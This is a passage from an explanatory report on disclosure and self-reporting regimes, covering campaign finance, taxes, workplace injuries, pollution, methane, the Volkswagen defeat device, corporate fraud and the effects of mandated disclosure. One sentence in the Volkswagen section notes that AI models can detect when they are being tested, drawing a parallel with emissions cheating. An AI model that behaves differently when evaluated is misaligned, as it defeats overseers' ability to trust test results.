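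Another test is whether publicity deters donors. *In the Shadows of Sunlight* (Wood and Spencer, 2016) tracked individual contributors to state campaigns between 2000 and 2008 and found that disclosure had a negligible chilling effect. Supporters of disclosure usually welcome this result because it suggests that honest people don't stop giving when their names become public. But it also poses a problem for the theory of deterrence, because if many donors were buying favors and feared exposure, some should have stopped. Perhaps there were too few of them to show up in the data, or perhaps they moved to channels where their names would stay hidden.

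### What voters do with donor information

The electoral argument for disclosure depends on voters learning who paid for a campaign and caring about it. The evidence that they care is fairly encouraging. *Learning from Campaign Finance Information* (Wood, 2021) reviews experiments, some of them Wood's own, in which people chose differently once they knew that anonymous donors supported a candidate.

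In one of these experiments, 504 people compared two invented candidates in a state senate primary. Some also saw a transparency grade for each candidate. One got a C because groups with anonymous donors supported the campaign, which lowered the candidate's score by about 9 points on a measure of how likely people were to vote for them. The other got an A for disclosing more than the law required and gained about 4 points. In a second experiment, with 1,490 people, candidates whose reports had left out contributions were 12 percentage points less likely to be chosen than candidates who had merely obeyed the law. Policy disagreements hardly changed this gap.

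However, candidates who had only missed a filing deadline also lost 12 points. Filing late is usually much less serious than omitting a donor, but if voters punish both equally, a campaign has no electoral reason to prefer the lesser offense.

Participants in the laboratory were also given the information, whereas real voters have to come across it and, in a general election, have party labels to go by. Outside the laboratory, the findings conflict. The political scientist Scott Basinger found no link between campaign finance scandals and later vote shares, but Grose and Wood found that such scandals were associated with lower vote shares and approval for incumbents in the 2000s. The incumbents with scandals were not selected at random in either study, because someone has to uncover a scandal, and opponents may search harder when an incumbent already looks weak.

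Together, the experiments and the 1976 audits support the claim that voters respond when a credible outsider tells them that a candidate broke the rules. They provide much less evidence that voters respond to ordinary filings, which no one has checked or summarized.

### Money that moves out of view

Voters can't respond to donors whose names they never see. Petry (2026), in *Money in Politics Roundup*, estimates that "dark money", or political spending by groups that don't reveal their funders (mostly nonprofits and shell companies), reached at least $1.9 billion in the 2024 federal races. That is nearly double the previous record, set in 2020. Petry works at the Brennan Center, which campaigns for stronger disclosure laws, but the figure is more likely to be too low than too high because it leaves out many kinds of online spending.

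Some of this money entered politics only because the U.S. Supreme Court struck down limits on independent political spending by corporations in *Citizens United* (2010), so disclosure did not drive all of it into hiding. But the way groups arrange their spending around the reporting rules does look like displacement.

Nonprofits that run television ads about a candidate without openly calling for votes generally have to report them to the FEC only if they air within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election. The Wesleyan Media Project (2025) found that One Nation, a Republican-leaning nonprofit, ran 3,700 ads costing nearly $4 million in Wisconsin's 2024 Senate race between the day after the primary and September 3, three days before the 60-day window opened. One Nation did not have to report any of this to the FEC as election spending. It stopped buying ads in all its races in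 early September.

Groups that want to advertise right up to election day can use a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it operates separately from the candidates. Super PACs must name their donors, but a donor can be a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its own donors. Last Best Place PAC ran about 39,000 ads in Montana's Senate race, and its main donor was a nonprofit called Majority Forward. Of the $2.2 billion that outside groups spent on broadcast ads in federal races, the Wesleyan Media Project traced only 20% to groups that fully disclosed their donors. Another 68% came from groups that name their donors but also accept money from undisclosed sources, and about 12% came from groups that disclosed nothing.

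Others comply in full, but their disclosures come too late to inform voters. In 2026 a new super PAC called Kentucky 4th PAC spent $6.5 million in the last weeks of a House primary to support the incumbent, Thomas Massie, who lost. It didn't have to file its fundraising report until after the vote, so voters couldn't see who had paid for its ads. AIPAC, a pro-Israel lobbying group, passed more than $5 million to two other groups shortly before congressional primaries in Illinois, and voters there also couldn't find out who had paid for the ads until after the primaries.

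Paid political promotion online may go unreported. According to Petry, payments to social media influencers fall outside the FEC's spending rules, and federal rules requiring influencers to disclose paid endorsements cover commercial products but not politics. More than a quarter of digital content creators said someone had approached them about promoting political content during the 2024 election. Campaigns can also buy an established account, wipe its history and rename it.

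All of the conduct described so far was probably legal, so only a change in the law would help. Auditing One Nation more thoroughly would have produced nothing, because the law didn't require the missing report. One proposed change is the federal Disclose Act, which would make every group that spends on federal campaigns name its major donors. The House has passed such measures several times, but they have not become law.

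Disclosure does not always help people discover violations. Prosecutors accused two businessmen, Lev Parnas and Igor Fruman, of passing more than $300,000 in foreign money through a limited liability company into American campaigns, including a super PAC that supported Donald Trump. Foreigners may not give to US campaigns, but the super PAC had to disclose only its donor, which was the company. Wood points out that the public could trace the money only as far as the company's name.

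A reader of the filings therefore can't tell lawful donors from unlawful ones, since both can appear as the name of a company or a nonprofit. Legal gaps not only remove information but also make illegal money harder to identify, because a lot of lawful money arrives in the same form. What counts as a violation can also depend on which law applies. California requires influencers to label paid political promotion, and some were accused of failing to do so during the state's 2026 race for governor. That failure would not violate federal rules.

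### Could disclosure help the corrupt?

So far the worry has been that disclosure reveals too little, but the legal scholar Michael Gilbert thinks it can also reveal useful information to the wrong people. In a paper with Benjamin Aiken and in later work, Gilbert starts from the fact that a corrupt deal can fail for the same reasons as a legal one. The two sides have to find each other, agree on a price, and trust each other to deliver.

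Disclosure can help people find partners for corrupt deals, which is otherwise dangerous because an offer to the wrong person can end in arrest. A developer who needs a vote on the city council can look up which members take money from other developers. A politician can use the same records to find people to press for money. In 2010 Eleanor Holmes Norton, who represents Washington, D.C., in the House, left a lobbyist a voicemail in which she expressed surprise that the lobbyist had given to other members of her committee but not to her.

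The records also help set the price, since they show what others have paid. Tom DeLay, once one of the most powerful Republicans in the House, kept a book of lobbyists' "friendly" and "unfriendly" contributions, and when lobbyists came for favors, he showed them where they stood. Neither example proves a corrupt bargain, but both politicians used the kind of information that disclosure makes easy to get.

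Trust is the hardest part of a corrupt deal, because no court will enforce a bribe. Gilbert, in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Campaign Finance Disclosure Laws*, argues that disclosure filings help donors and politicians judge whom to trust. The filings show politicians which donors reward those who cooperate, and donors can compare them with voting records to see which politicians repay their supporters. After a deal, a politician can also check that the money went where the donor promised. The filing is better proof than the donor's word because a false report is a crime.

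Disclosure deters some corrupt deals and makes others easier, and Gilbert doesn't claim that it increases corruption overall. The balance could differ from place to place. In a town where politicians and contractors have known each other for years, they learn almost nothing new from published donations, but a local reporter may learn a lot. Where politicians come and go and prosecutors already have good sources, disclosure might help the corrupt more than it helps those prosecutors.

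One reply is that the politician usually knows who gave even without public filings. A donor can mention the gift or show a bank transfer, and a campaign has to track its own money. If so, ending the filings would deprive voters and prosecutors of information that the donor and politician would still have. This objection is strongest for direct contributions. Gilbert's argument is stronger for money given to other groups, whose books the politician doesn't see, and for strangers looking for a first partner.

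Many large donors also go to some trouble to keep their names out of the filings, which fits poorly with the idea that publicity mainly helps the corrupt. This doesn't settle the question, because a donor may hide from the public and still tell the politician. Dark money of this kind would be worse than either full disclosure or full secrecy, since the politician would know who gave the money but the public couldn't check whether the donor received favors in return.

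### Hiding the donor from the candidate

In 1998 the law professor Ian Ayres and the economist Jeremy Bulow proposed hiding donors' identities from candidates instead. Their article, *The Donation Booth*, bases the idea on the secret ballot. When people voted in public, a politician could pay for a vote and watch the voter cast it. Once voting became secret, the politician could no longer check how the person had voted, so buying votes became a poor investment. Ayres and Bulow wanted to make contributions secret too, by sending them through blind trusts that would pass the money to the candidate without revealing who had given it.

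Donors could still tell the candidate that they had given, but so could people who had given nothing. If a senator would do a favor for a $100,000 contribution, and 10 people say they made one but only four did, each claim is worth $40,000 on average. Because the senator can't tell the four from the six, the four would get the same favor if they kept their money. Once they realize this, fewer of them give, and the senator has even less reason to believe the next claim.

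For this to work, donors must be unable to prove their gifts. A canceled check would prove a gift unless the donor could secretly take the money back, so a later version of the plan, by Ayres and the law professor Bruce Ackerman, gives donors a few days to revoke a gift. The trust would also have to spread large gifts over time. Otherwise a donor could promise a specific amount, such as $83,000, and the candidate could check whether it arrived the next day.

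Under the plan, the trust would handle every contribution, so it would have an independent record of them and could enforce the contribution limits without relying on campaigns to report their own violations. But someone would have to audit the trust, and a single leak to a candidate would allow those who heard it to trade favors for contributions again.

Under this arrangement, voters would no longer know that an oil company or a union had funded a candidate, which they may want to know even if nobody has promised anything. Ayres and Bulow would answer that a candidate who doesn't know about the oil company's money has no reason to return the favor. That answer is less persuasive for donors who give because they already agree with the candidate, since knowing who they are would still help voters predict what the candidate will do.

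The more serious objection is that donors who must give secretly can instead pay for television ads that the candidate will see. American courts have protected such independent spending since *Buckley*, and super PACs have made it easy. Unless the donation booth also covered this spending, it would mostly restrict the smaller donors who give directly, while the biggest donors would still let candidates know what they had done.

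### What would settle the question

The existing evidence can't show whether Gilbert or the defenders of disclosure are right, because both expect some corrupt deals after a disclosure law and neither can count them. A useful test would need a measure of favors that doesn't depend on prosecutors.

Suppose a state collects the names of all donors but publishes only those who give more than $5,000, and then lowers the threshold to $1,000. Researchers with confidential access to the records could compare donors who gave between those amounts with similar people who gave nothing, to see which group won more public contracts or permits before and after the change. Donors above $5,000, whose names were always public, would help them account for other changes in the state. The newly visible donors should do worse than before if publicity mainly deters favors, and better if Gilbert's effect is stronger.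 The researchers would also have to watch for donors who cut their gifts to $999 or moved them to a nonprofit, which would be a useful finding in itself.

Researchers could run a similar test of the donation booth in elections with little outside spending, perhaps for city councils. They would need access to the trust's records to compare how officials treated real donors and people who had only claimed to give.

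It is easier to find out whether checking reports makes campaigns more honest. The 1976 audits could not show this because candidates learned of them only after the campaign. A state could announce before an election that it would audit 5% of campaigns in some districts and 30% in others. If it chose the districts at random, it could compare violation rates in the two groups afterward. The auditors would have to examine bank records equally closely in both groups, and the state would have to protect their budget from the legislators they audited.

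Lobbying reports are not checked against records held by the people being lobbied. The GAO could draw a random sample of officials, go through their calendars and visitor logs, and count the meetings with paid advocates that appear in no lobbying report. Some of those advocates would be exempt, because the law generally doesn't treat someone as a lobbyist for a client if lobbying takes up less than 20% of the time they spend working for that client over three months. The remaining meetings would give the first estimate of how much reportable lobbying goes unreported, although it would miss any conversation that the official kept off the calendar.

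## How accurate are reports that companies and taxpayers make about themselves?

Comparing lobbying reports with officials' calendars would show how much lobbyists leave out. Tax authorities routinely make this kind of comparison, because employers and banks report to them much of the income that taxpayers must also declare. To check reports of injuries and pollution, researchers have usually had to find or create the second record themselves. They have found large gaps between the records, not all of which came from lying.

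### Income that someone else also reports

For *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues ran an experiment with the Danish tax authority on a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers. The authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest.

The auditors found that taxpayers did not declare about 0.3% of the income that an employer, bank or other third party had also reported. They did not declare roughly 40% of the income that no third party reported, such as self-employment earnings. Because third parties reported about 95% of all income, overall evasion was modest.

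The next year the authority sent letters to randomly chosen people in both groups, threatening to audit their next return. People who got a letter declared more self-reported income, and so did people who had been audited the year before. Neither the letters nor the earlier audits changed the income that third parties reported. Taxpayers had probably left out much of the missing income on purpose, because a threatening letter doesn't teach anyone to keep better accounts, although it might make them recheck their figures.

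The letters went only to employees, and they too adjusted only the income that nobody else reported. This suggests that people who run their own businesses are not simply less honest than people who earn wages. In the model of self-reporting, the detection probability p is close to 100% for a Danish salary, so even someone willing to cheat has no reason to hide it.

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, finds the same pattern. According to the Tax Policy Center's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, Americans report their wages with 99% accuracy, but the misreporting rate is about 55% for income that third parties report little or not at all, such as some rent and the profits of some farms and one-person businesses. In the Government Accountability Office's breakdown for 2014 to 2016, the rate was about 6% for income such as interest,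 which banks report without withholding tax, and about 15% for income that third parties report only in part, such as capital gains.

The 55% is not directly comparable with the Danish 40%, because the IRS adds an estimate of the income its auditors miss. The 55% is also getting old, because the IRS projected its latest figures, for 2022, from the behavior it had estimated for earlier years instead of measuring it again. It estimates that individuals avoided $381 billion in tax that year by underreporting income. CRFB's *IRS Estimates a $606 Billion Tax Gap for 2022*, a summary by a group that campaigns for lower deficits, attributes 47% of this amount to income with little or no third-party reporting.

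Third-party reporting works less well when both sides gain from hiding a payment. An employer who pays part of a wage in cash may save on payroll taxes while the worker saves on income tax, so neither will tell the tax authority. Most employers and banks have little to gain from such a deal, and a large employer would have to trust too many people to keep quiet.

### Injuries missing from the log

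American employers must log work-related injuries and illnesses, and the government's annual injury survey relies on those logs. An injured worker may also appear in other records, such as claims for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays for injuries at work. In a 2006 study, Kenneth Rosenman and colleagues compared several of these records in Michigan for 1999 to 2001. The national survey had missed 61% of the injuries and illnesses they found.

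They then estimated how many cases were missing from all of the records, using a method that biologists developed to count animals. Suppose employers' logs list 400 injuries, insurance claims list 500, and 200 injuries appear in both. The logs therefore contain 40% of the injuries in the insurance records. If they also contain 40% of all injuries, the total must be 1,000, because 400 is 40% of 1,000. In general, if one list has *a* cases, the other has *b*, and *m* appear in both, the estimated total is

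a × b / m

With this adjustment, the share missing from the national survey in Michigan rose to as much as 68%.

The formula assumes that an injury on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second list. This is doubtful, since a broken leg is more likely than a sore back to reach both the log and the insurer. This tendency increases the overlap, so the formula gives too low a total. But if an employer persuades injured workers to use one system instead of the other, the overlap shrinks and the total is too high.

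Neither calculation shows why a case was missing. Employers have to decide whether work caused an injury and whether it needed more than first aid, since minor cases generally don't belong in the log. Some make honest mistakes. But an employer can also keep an injury out of the log without writing anything false, by making sure the worker gets only first aid.

In a 2009 report on injury records, the GAO found that employers or workers had pressured more than a third of the occupational health practitioners it surveyed to provide too little treatment, so that the employer would not have to record the case. Workers also had reasons not to report injuries, such as fear of losing their jobs or a bonus for a month without accidents. Each year, the federal workplace safety agency audited the logs of about 250 of the roughly 130,000 worksites in high-hazard industries. It did not routinely interview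 workers during these audits, although they were the people most likely to know about injuries missing from the logs.

### Factories that estimate their own pollution

The US Toxics Release Inventory, in which more than 21,000 industrial facilities report their releases of toxic chemicals, relies on companies' own estimates. A company can, for example, subtract the amount of a chemical in its products and waste from the amount it bought, and report the difference as a release. Congress knew that the estimates might be inaccurate, according to the National Academies' *Accuracy of Toxic Chemical Release Estimates*.

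*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the air emissions that plants reported with chemical concentrations at EPA pollution monitors. The plants reported large drops in emissions, but the monitors did not always record similar drops.

Plants' reports and air monitor readings measure different things, so some disagreement is to be expected. A plant reports how many pounds of a chemical it released over a year, whereas a monitor measures how much of the chemical is in the air at one place, which also depends on the wind and other nearby sources. Monitor readings can therefore give reason to doubt the reports from an area without showing which plant's figures are wrong.

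De Marchi and Hamilton also looked for signs of error in the reported numbers themselves, using a regularity called Benford's law. In many sets of figures that range from very small to very large, about 30% of the numbers begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% begin with a 9. The expected share of numbers beginning with the digit d is

log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

People who guess or make up numbers usually don't reproduce the pattern of digits that Benford's law predicts. The reported figures for lead and nitric acid departed from this pattern, and De Marchi and Hamilton concluded that plants were probably not estimating their releases of these two heavily regulated chemicals accurately. Zahren, Iverson and colleagues later used the same law to test lead reports over time and found that they had become more accurate (*Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, 2014).

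Passing a digit test is weak evidence of honesty. If every plant reported half of its true emissions, the reports would still follow Benford's law, because multiplying numbers that follow the law by the same amount preserves the pattern. Failing the test isn't proof of lying either, since an engineer who rounds rough estimates can also disturb the pattern.

A case investigated by the news organization ProPublica shows how large an honest error can be. In 2016, Boeing's plant in Portland, Oregon, reported releasing 1,954 pounds of chromium compounds into the air, up from 164 pounds the year before. The figure rose to 5,556 pounds in 2017 and stayed near that level for two more years. The EPA assumed that a fifth of the reported amount was hexavalent chromium, which causes cancer, and its data made the area around the plant look like one of the most dangerous in the country. But Boeing had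 told the state's environmental agency that it released only 0.53 pounds of hexavalent chromium in 2016.

The state's figure was more accurate. In its federal reports, Boeing had begun counting the chromium in all the materials it bought, but forgot to subtract what stayed on its airplanes or ended up in its pollution filters. Oregon makes companies submit their calculations and checks them closely, and its files on the plant included tests of what came out of the smokestacks. The EPA had asked Boeing about the federal figures, but seems not to have investigated further after Boeing replied that they were accurate.

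Boeing had no reason to exaggerate its own pollution, so this was almost certainly a mistake. An audit of documents could catch it because the error was in the calculation.

ProPublica then tried to contact the 200 facilities that appeared to create the highest cancer risks. Of the 109 that answered, 29% said that their reports contained errors, such as a number in the wrong place. The share among all facilities may differ, because ProPublica had picked those with the worst apparent risks, a group that will include some that overstated their emissions. A facility that had understated its emissions was less likely to be on the list, and if it was, it had less reason to correct the record.

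There is also evidence of understatement, though much of it concerns the formulas that companies use. Many facilities estimate their pollution by multiplying their activity by an emission factor, which is an average amount of pollution for a given industrial process. In 2006 the EPA's inspector general concluded that these factors had significantly underestimated pollution from several industries. Some plants may be releasing twice what they report, even if they apply the factor exactly as the rules allow.

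The loose standards also make dishonesty hard to prove. After the EPA decided that the gas ethylene oxide was 30 times more likely to cause cancer than it had thought, several facilities revised their past reports, which eliminated much of the reported pollution. They may have checked more carefully because the number now mattered, or looked for a method that gave a lower one. Without measurements from the time, the EPA would struggle to tell which. Its penalties under the program are almost always for failing to report rather than for reporting the wrong amount.

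### Methane measured from the air

Methane, the main component of natural gas, is a powerful greenhouse gas that leaks from wells, pipes and tanks. Companies and the EPA have mostly estimated these leaks by counting equipment and multiplying by an expected leak rate. Researchers can now check the totals using aircraft and satellites, which carry instruments that measure sunlight reflected from the ground. Methane absorbs particular wavelengths, so the missing light indicates how much of the gas is in the air below. Researchers then use wind data to work out how fast it is escaping.

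Gas Outlook's *Methane emissions from oil and gas 3x higher than official estimates* describes a survey in which researchers made nearly a million measurements across major US production sites. They found that emissions were about three times as high as the government's figures.

The newest large comparison uses data from MethaneSAT, an Environmental Defense Fund satellite that observed oil and gas regions around the world from March 2024 to June 2025. Overall, methane emissions were 50% higher than in the EPA's inventory and a widely used global one. The gap was much larger in some places, such as the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico, which produces nearly half of US oil. Emissions there were almost four times the EPA's estimate, Gizmodo reported. The basin was releasing about 410 metric tons an hour, according to Inside Climate News' *MethaneSAT Releases First Global Assessment of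 Oil and Gas Climate Pollution*.

Satellite estimates also have errors. Researchers have to assume that a satellite's occasional passes over a region captured typical emissions, and they have to subtract methane from other sources, such as cattle and landfills. But only a very large error could produce a fourfold gap, and the aircraft survey, which used different instruments, also found far more methane than the official figures show.

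The formula can produce a gap this large without anyone lying. Suppose a region has 1,000 well sites, and the formula assumes that each leaks 1 kilogram of methane an hour, for a total of 1,000 kilograms an hour. That may be right for 990 of them. But if each of the other 10 has a valve stuck open and leaks 300 kilograms an hour, the region emits almost 4,000 kilograms an hour. Counting the equipment can't reveal the stuck valves, and the operators may not know about them.

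These comparisons also test a government inventory for a whole region rather than any one company's report. A total that is four times too low doesn't show which operator's figure is wrong, or whether any operator broke the law. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse opened an investigation into the Permian discrepancy in 2026. To assign responsibility, investigators would need measurements of individual sites, which aircraft can make much more easily than a satellite designed to map whole regions.

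The United States at least has figures good enough to check. The International Energy Agency's *Global Methane Tracker 2026* (2026) lists the ten largest emitters of methane from fossil fuels. It rates data availability as moderate for the United States and as limited or nonexistent for the other nine, including China and Russia.

### Cars that ran cleaner in the laboratory

Volkswagen's diesel cars differ from all of these cases because regulators had measurements, and the measurements were correct. To sell a car in the United States, a manufacturer has to show that the car's exhaust meets federal limits in a standard laboratory test. Volkswagen's diesels passed this test, in which the car sits on rollers while a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds.

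In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on ordinary roads. The group expected American diesels to be cleaner than European ones and hoped to use them as an example, not to find fraud. The engineers put portable measuring equipment in the cars and drove them through cities, on highways and up hills.

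On the road, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. A Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, while the third car, a BMW, generally stayed at or below it. The BMW's results made it hard to blame the test equipment or argue that no diesel could meet the standard on the road. Both Volkswagens had passed laboratory tests by California's air regulator.

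Volkswagen first blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars for a software update that barely helped. It admitted the truth in September 2015, after regulators made clear that they would not approve its next year's diesels without an explanation. Its software detected when a car was being tested from information such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure. It turned the pollution controls fully on during tests and weakened them on the road. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

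This was deliberate deception, but repeating the official test would never have exposed it. The cars would have genuinely passed each time, making regulators more confident in a false conclusion. The test followed a fixed schedule so that regulators could compare cars, but the software used that schedule to detect when to behave differently. The engineers in West Virginia succeeded because they measured the cars in conditions that the software didn't treat as a test. The same problem now arises with AI models that can detect when they are being tested.

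### Estimating fraud that nobody found

Large American companies must have an outside auditor check their accounts, and the auditor can ask banks and customers to confirm what the company claims. Even so, *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that only about a third of accounting fraud comes to light in normal times.

Researchers estimated the amount of undetected fraud by using the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which audited about a fifth of large US listed companies. In late 2001, a huge fraud at one of its clients, the energy company Enron, became public. Andersen's other clients came under suspicion and had to find new auditors, who had a strong incentive to look for problems they might otherwise be blamed for. Journalists and investors were also searching these companies for further scandals.

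Dyck and colleagues counted only frauds that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Nobody had expected Andersen to collapse, so companies could not have improved their conduct in anticipation of the extra scrutiny. The published results imply that auditors helped expose frauds at 7 of 353 former Andersen clients (2.0%) and 14 of 2,404 other companies (0.6%).

If Andersen's clients had committed fraud at the same rate as other companies, and the extra scrutiny exposed all of it, then the true rate in both groups was 2.0%. Ordinary scrutiny had found only 0.6%, so the share it caught was

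rate found at other companies / rate found at former Andersen clients

or about 29%. The same calculation gives 34% for restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, leaving out simple clerical errors. Combining the two measures gives 33%, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%.

If Andersen had been an unusually lax auditor, its clients might have committed more fraud, and the method would overstate how much fraud goes undetected at other companies. Dyck and colleagues found no sign of this in the clients' accounts from 1998 to 2000. They also repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the extra attention had faded. In that period, former Andersen clients no longer had significantly more fraud exposed than other companies. These checks make the problem less likely, but they can't rule out a difference in fraud that nobody detected in either period.

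The estimate assumes that the new auditors found all the fraud, which is surely false. Any fraud they missed would make the true detection rate even lower than a third. A more serious concern is that nervous new auditors may have demanded restatements over judgments that another careful auditor would have accepted, which would make misconduct look more common than it was.

The study's best-known estimate, that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year, comes from dividing the average share of companies implicated in lawsuits each year, 3.4%, by a detection rate of 33%. But that rate is based on auditor-detected fraud and restatements. For securities lawsuits themselves, the Andersen comparison gives a detection rate of 47%, which would put the total nearer 7%. Dyck and colleagues prefer the lower rate because new auditors are less likely to uncover the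 other kinds of misconduct behind these lawsuits. All the cases ended in settlements, so no court established that the companies had intended to deceive anyone.

In 35% of the securities fraud cases that Dyck and colleagues had collected for an earlier study, the company had failed to tell investors about another violation of the law. For example, after prosecutors charged the auction house Sotheby's with fixing prices with its rival Christie's, shareholders sued it for not disclosing how much of its revenue depended on the scheme. The accounts correctly recorded real revenue, so a new auditor could have checked every figure without finding anything wrong.

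## Do companies behave better when they must disclose?

Having to publish a report, even an inaccurate one, can improve a company's conduct if it makes managers fix problems they would rather not report. To test this, researchers need a measure of the conduct itself. They have good measures for mines and other workplaces, where government inspectors saw the violations before anyone publicized them.

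### Publicity for what inspectors had found

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded by adding a mine safety provision to the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mostly about banks. Mine owners that are registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, now have to list serious safety citations in their financial reports. They must also announce any order over an imminent danger within four business days. All of this was already public. Inspectors wrote the citations, and the mine safety agency had published them on its website since 2000.

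*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared mines belonging to 151 SEC-registered owners with mines whose owners were not registered. Citations per hour of inspection fell 11% at the covered mines relative to the others, and injuries fell 13%. The two groups had followed similar trends before the disclosure law.

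Citations for minor violations, which owners don't have to disclose, fell along with those for serious ones. Minor citations should have risen if inspectors had started recording serious violations as minor once a serious citation brought bad publicity. The injury figures are more open to doubt because mine operators report safety information to the agency themselves, according to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* Christensen and colleagues therefore counted only deaths, permanent disabilities and injuries that kept someone off work for at least a week, which are hard to hide.

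Repeating public information had an effect, perhaps because few people visited the agency's website and it often listed a mine under a subsidiary whose parent company was hard to identify. Before the law, share prices showed no clear reaction when the agency posted an imminent danger order. After the law, they fell by an average of 0.7% over five trading days, though this result is only weakly significant. Mutual funds also reduced their holdings.

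Coal mines covered by the rule improved but also produced 7.1% less per hour of work, which raised their labor costs by about 0.9% of revenue. This drop in productivity is further evidence that the mines changed how they worked, since better paperwork alone would not have slowed production.

Publicity about one company can also change how its neighbors behave. In 2009 the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, began issuing press releases whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff of $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the rest. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used this cutoff to measure the effect of the publicity. Where the cutoff was $40,000, an employer fined $41,000 had probably behaved much like one fined $39,000, but only the first got a press release.

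After a press release, other workplaces in the same industry within 5 kilometers had 73% fewer violations. The reduction was about 36% within 10 kilometers and 30% within 50, according to Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020). Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to achieve the same improvement as one press release. Johnson's 2017 draft of *Regulation by Shaming* put the number at 40 or more, so the estimate depends heavily on the method. The draft also reports fewer inspections triggered by deaths and other serious accidents, which are harder for an employer to hide than an omission from an injury log.

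The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), a summary of the published article, reports that when OSHA publicized violations, workplaces improved only in areas with strong unions. This suggests that workers used the news to demand safer conditions, rather than that employers simply came to expect more inspections after reading about a neighbor's fine. OSHA could publicize these violations only because its inspectors had found them, so the study doesn't show what would happen if employers had to announce their own.

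### Wells that neighbors could find

Fracking companies pump fluid into rock at high pressure to release oil and gas, and their wells bring up large amounts of salty, often toxic wastewater. From around 2010, many American states made companies disclose where each newly fractured well was, who operated it and which chemicals the fluid contained. *Internalizing Externalities* (Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon, 2025) combines data on 154,324 wells in 16 states with 325,351 measurements of water quality in the surrounding areas.

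The researchers measured four salts typical of fracking wastewater. After the mandates took effect, concentrations fell by 9% to 14% in areas with fracking, compared with nearby areas without it, although the drop in one salt, bromide, was generally not statistically significant. Salt levels tend to jump three to six months after drilling starts, when a new well produces a lot of wastewater. These jumps shrank by 22% after the mandates. Areas that had only conventional wells, which the mandates didn't cover, showed no significant drop.

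Companies could not have produced this result by changing what they reported, because the salt readings came from water monitoring stations. The stations had also taken readings before the mandates, but it is hard to tell from a reading which company polluted the water. The mandated disclosures showed where the wells were and who ran them. Local news coverage, protests and volunteering for anti-fracking groups increased soon afterward, and salt levels fell more in counties with a local newspaper or environmental group.

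Bonetti and colleagues also found fewer spills and leaks, especially of wastewater. Companies had to disclose the chemicals they pumped into the ground, but the main improvement was in how they handled what came back up. The location of the well may therefore have mattered more than the list of chemicals, because neighbors could drive to the well but would struggle to check the list.

### Emissions that companies measure themselves

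Since 2010, thousands of American industrial facilities have had to measure their greenhouse gas emissions and report them to the EPA, which first published the figures in January 2012. *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) compared these facilities with similar ones in Canada, where the largest emitters had been reporting since 2004. After publication, the American facilities' reported emissions fell by 7.9% relative to those of the Canadian facilities.

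The evidence that facilities cut emissions came from their own reports, which they certified themselves. The EPA ran electronic checks and could ask about odd figures, but it had not taken any enforcement action under the program when Tomar wrote. Tomar also found no significant drop in emissions while facilities were reporting to the EPA but the public couldn't see the figures. This supports the idea that publicity makes companies cut emissions, but publicity also gives them a reason to make their figures look better.

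Tomar attributes the cuts to managers comparing their facilities with those of competitors. The manager of a cement plant might learn that a rival burned less fuel for each ton of cement and look for a way to do the same. In support of this explanation, facilities that looked unusually carbon-intensive in the published 2010 figures made larger cuts in 2012. The 2011 figures, which were more recent but not yet public, did not predict which facilities would cut. The gap between high and low emitters in the same industry also narrowed.

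At least part of the reduction was probably real. Managers embarrassed by the comparison could have produced both patterns by switching to an estimation method that gave lower figures, as some companies seem to have done in toxic chemical reporting. But the program can require continuous measurement at the largest furnaces and boilers, which leaves less room for this there. Companies' capital spending also rose by about 2.5% of their assets relative to Canadian companies, and a change in estimation method would not easily explain that.

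Emissions can fall at one facility without falling overall. Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues studied the same program and found that companies reduced their carbon intensity, or emissions relative to the size of their business, but not their total emissions. Power plants, which Tomar left out, provide a possible reason. According to NBER's *Emissions Disclosure Requirements Lower CO₂ Output* (2021), emissions fell by more than 7% at large plants that had to disclose them but rose by at least 25% at some small plants that were exempt. A company that owns both kinds can improve its published figures through displacement, by generating more of its electricity at the exempt plants.

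Britain has required listed companies to publish their emissions since 2013. Researchers who compared these companies with others in Europe found that emissions fell by about 8%. Their data came from a public register that already listed each plant's emissions before the mandate. The new rule mainly combined these figures into company totals, so making public information easier to find seems to have changed conduct, as it did with the American mines.

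In September 2025 the EPA announced that it would seek to end its Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, according to EDGI's *Trends and Accountability in EPA Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program Data* (2026). Ending the program would create a natural test of whether emissions rise again without disclosure, but it would also eliminate the data needed for that test at many facilities.

### Hedge funds under changing rules

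Hedge funds went through a similar change, and they kept reporting their returns to investors after the disclosure rule ended. These funds pool money from wealthy people and institutions. Investors usually can't see a fund's trades, so a fund that exaggerates its returns has a good chance of going undetected.

In 2004 the SEC adopted a rule that required most hedge funds to register with the agency. A court struck down the rule in 2006, which allowed funds to withdraw, but the SEC reintroduced registration in 2011 under the Dodd-Frank Act. The legal scholar Colleen Honigsberg used these changes to study whether funds reported their returns accurately, and summarized the results in *The Effects of Mandatory Disclosure Rules on Hedge Fund Governance* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Misreporting fell at funds that had to register and rose at those that withdrew after the court's decision.

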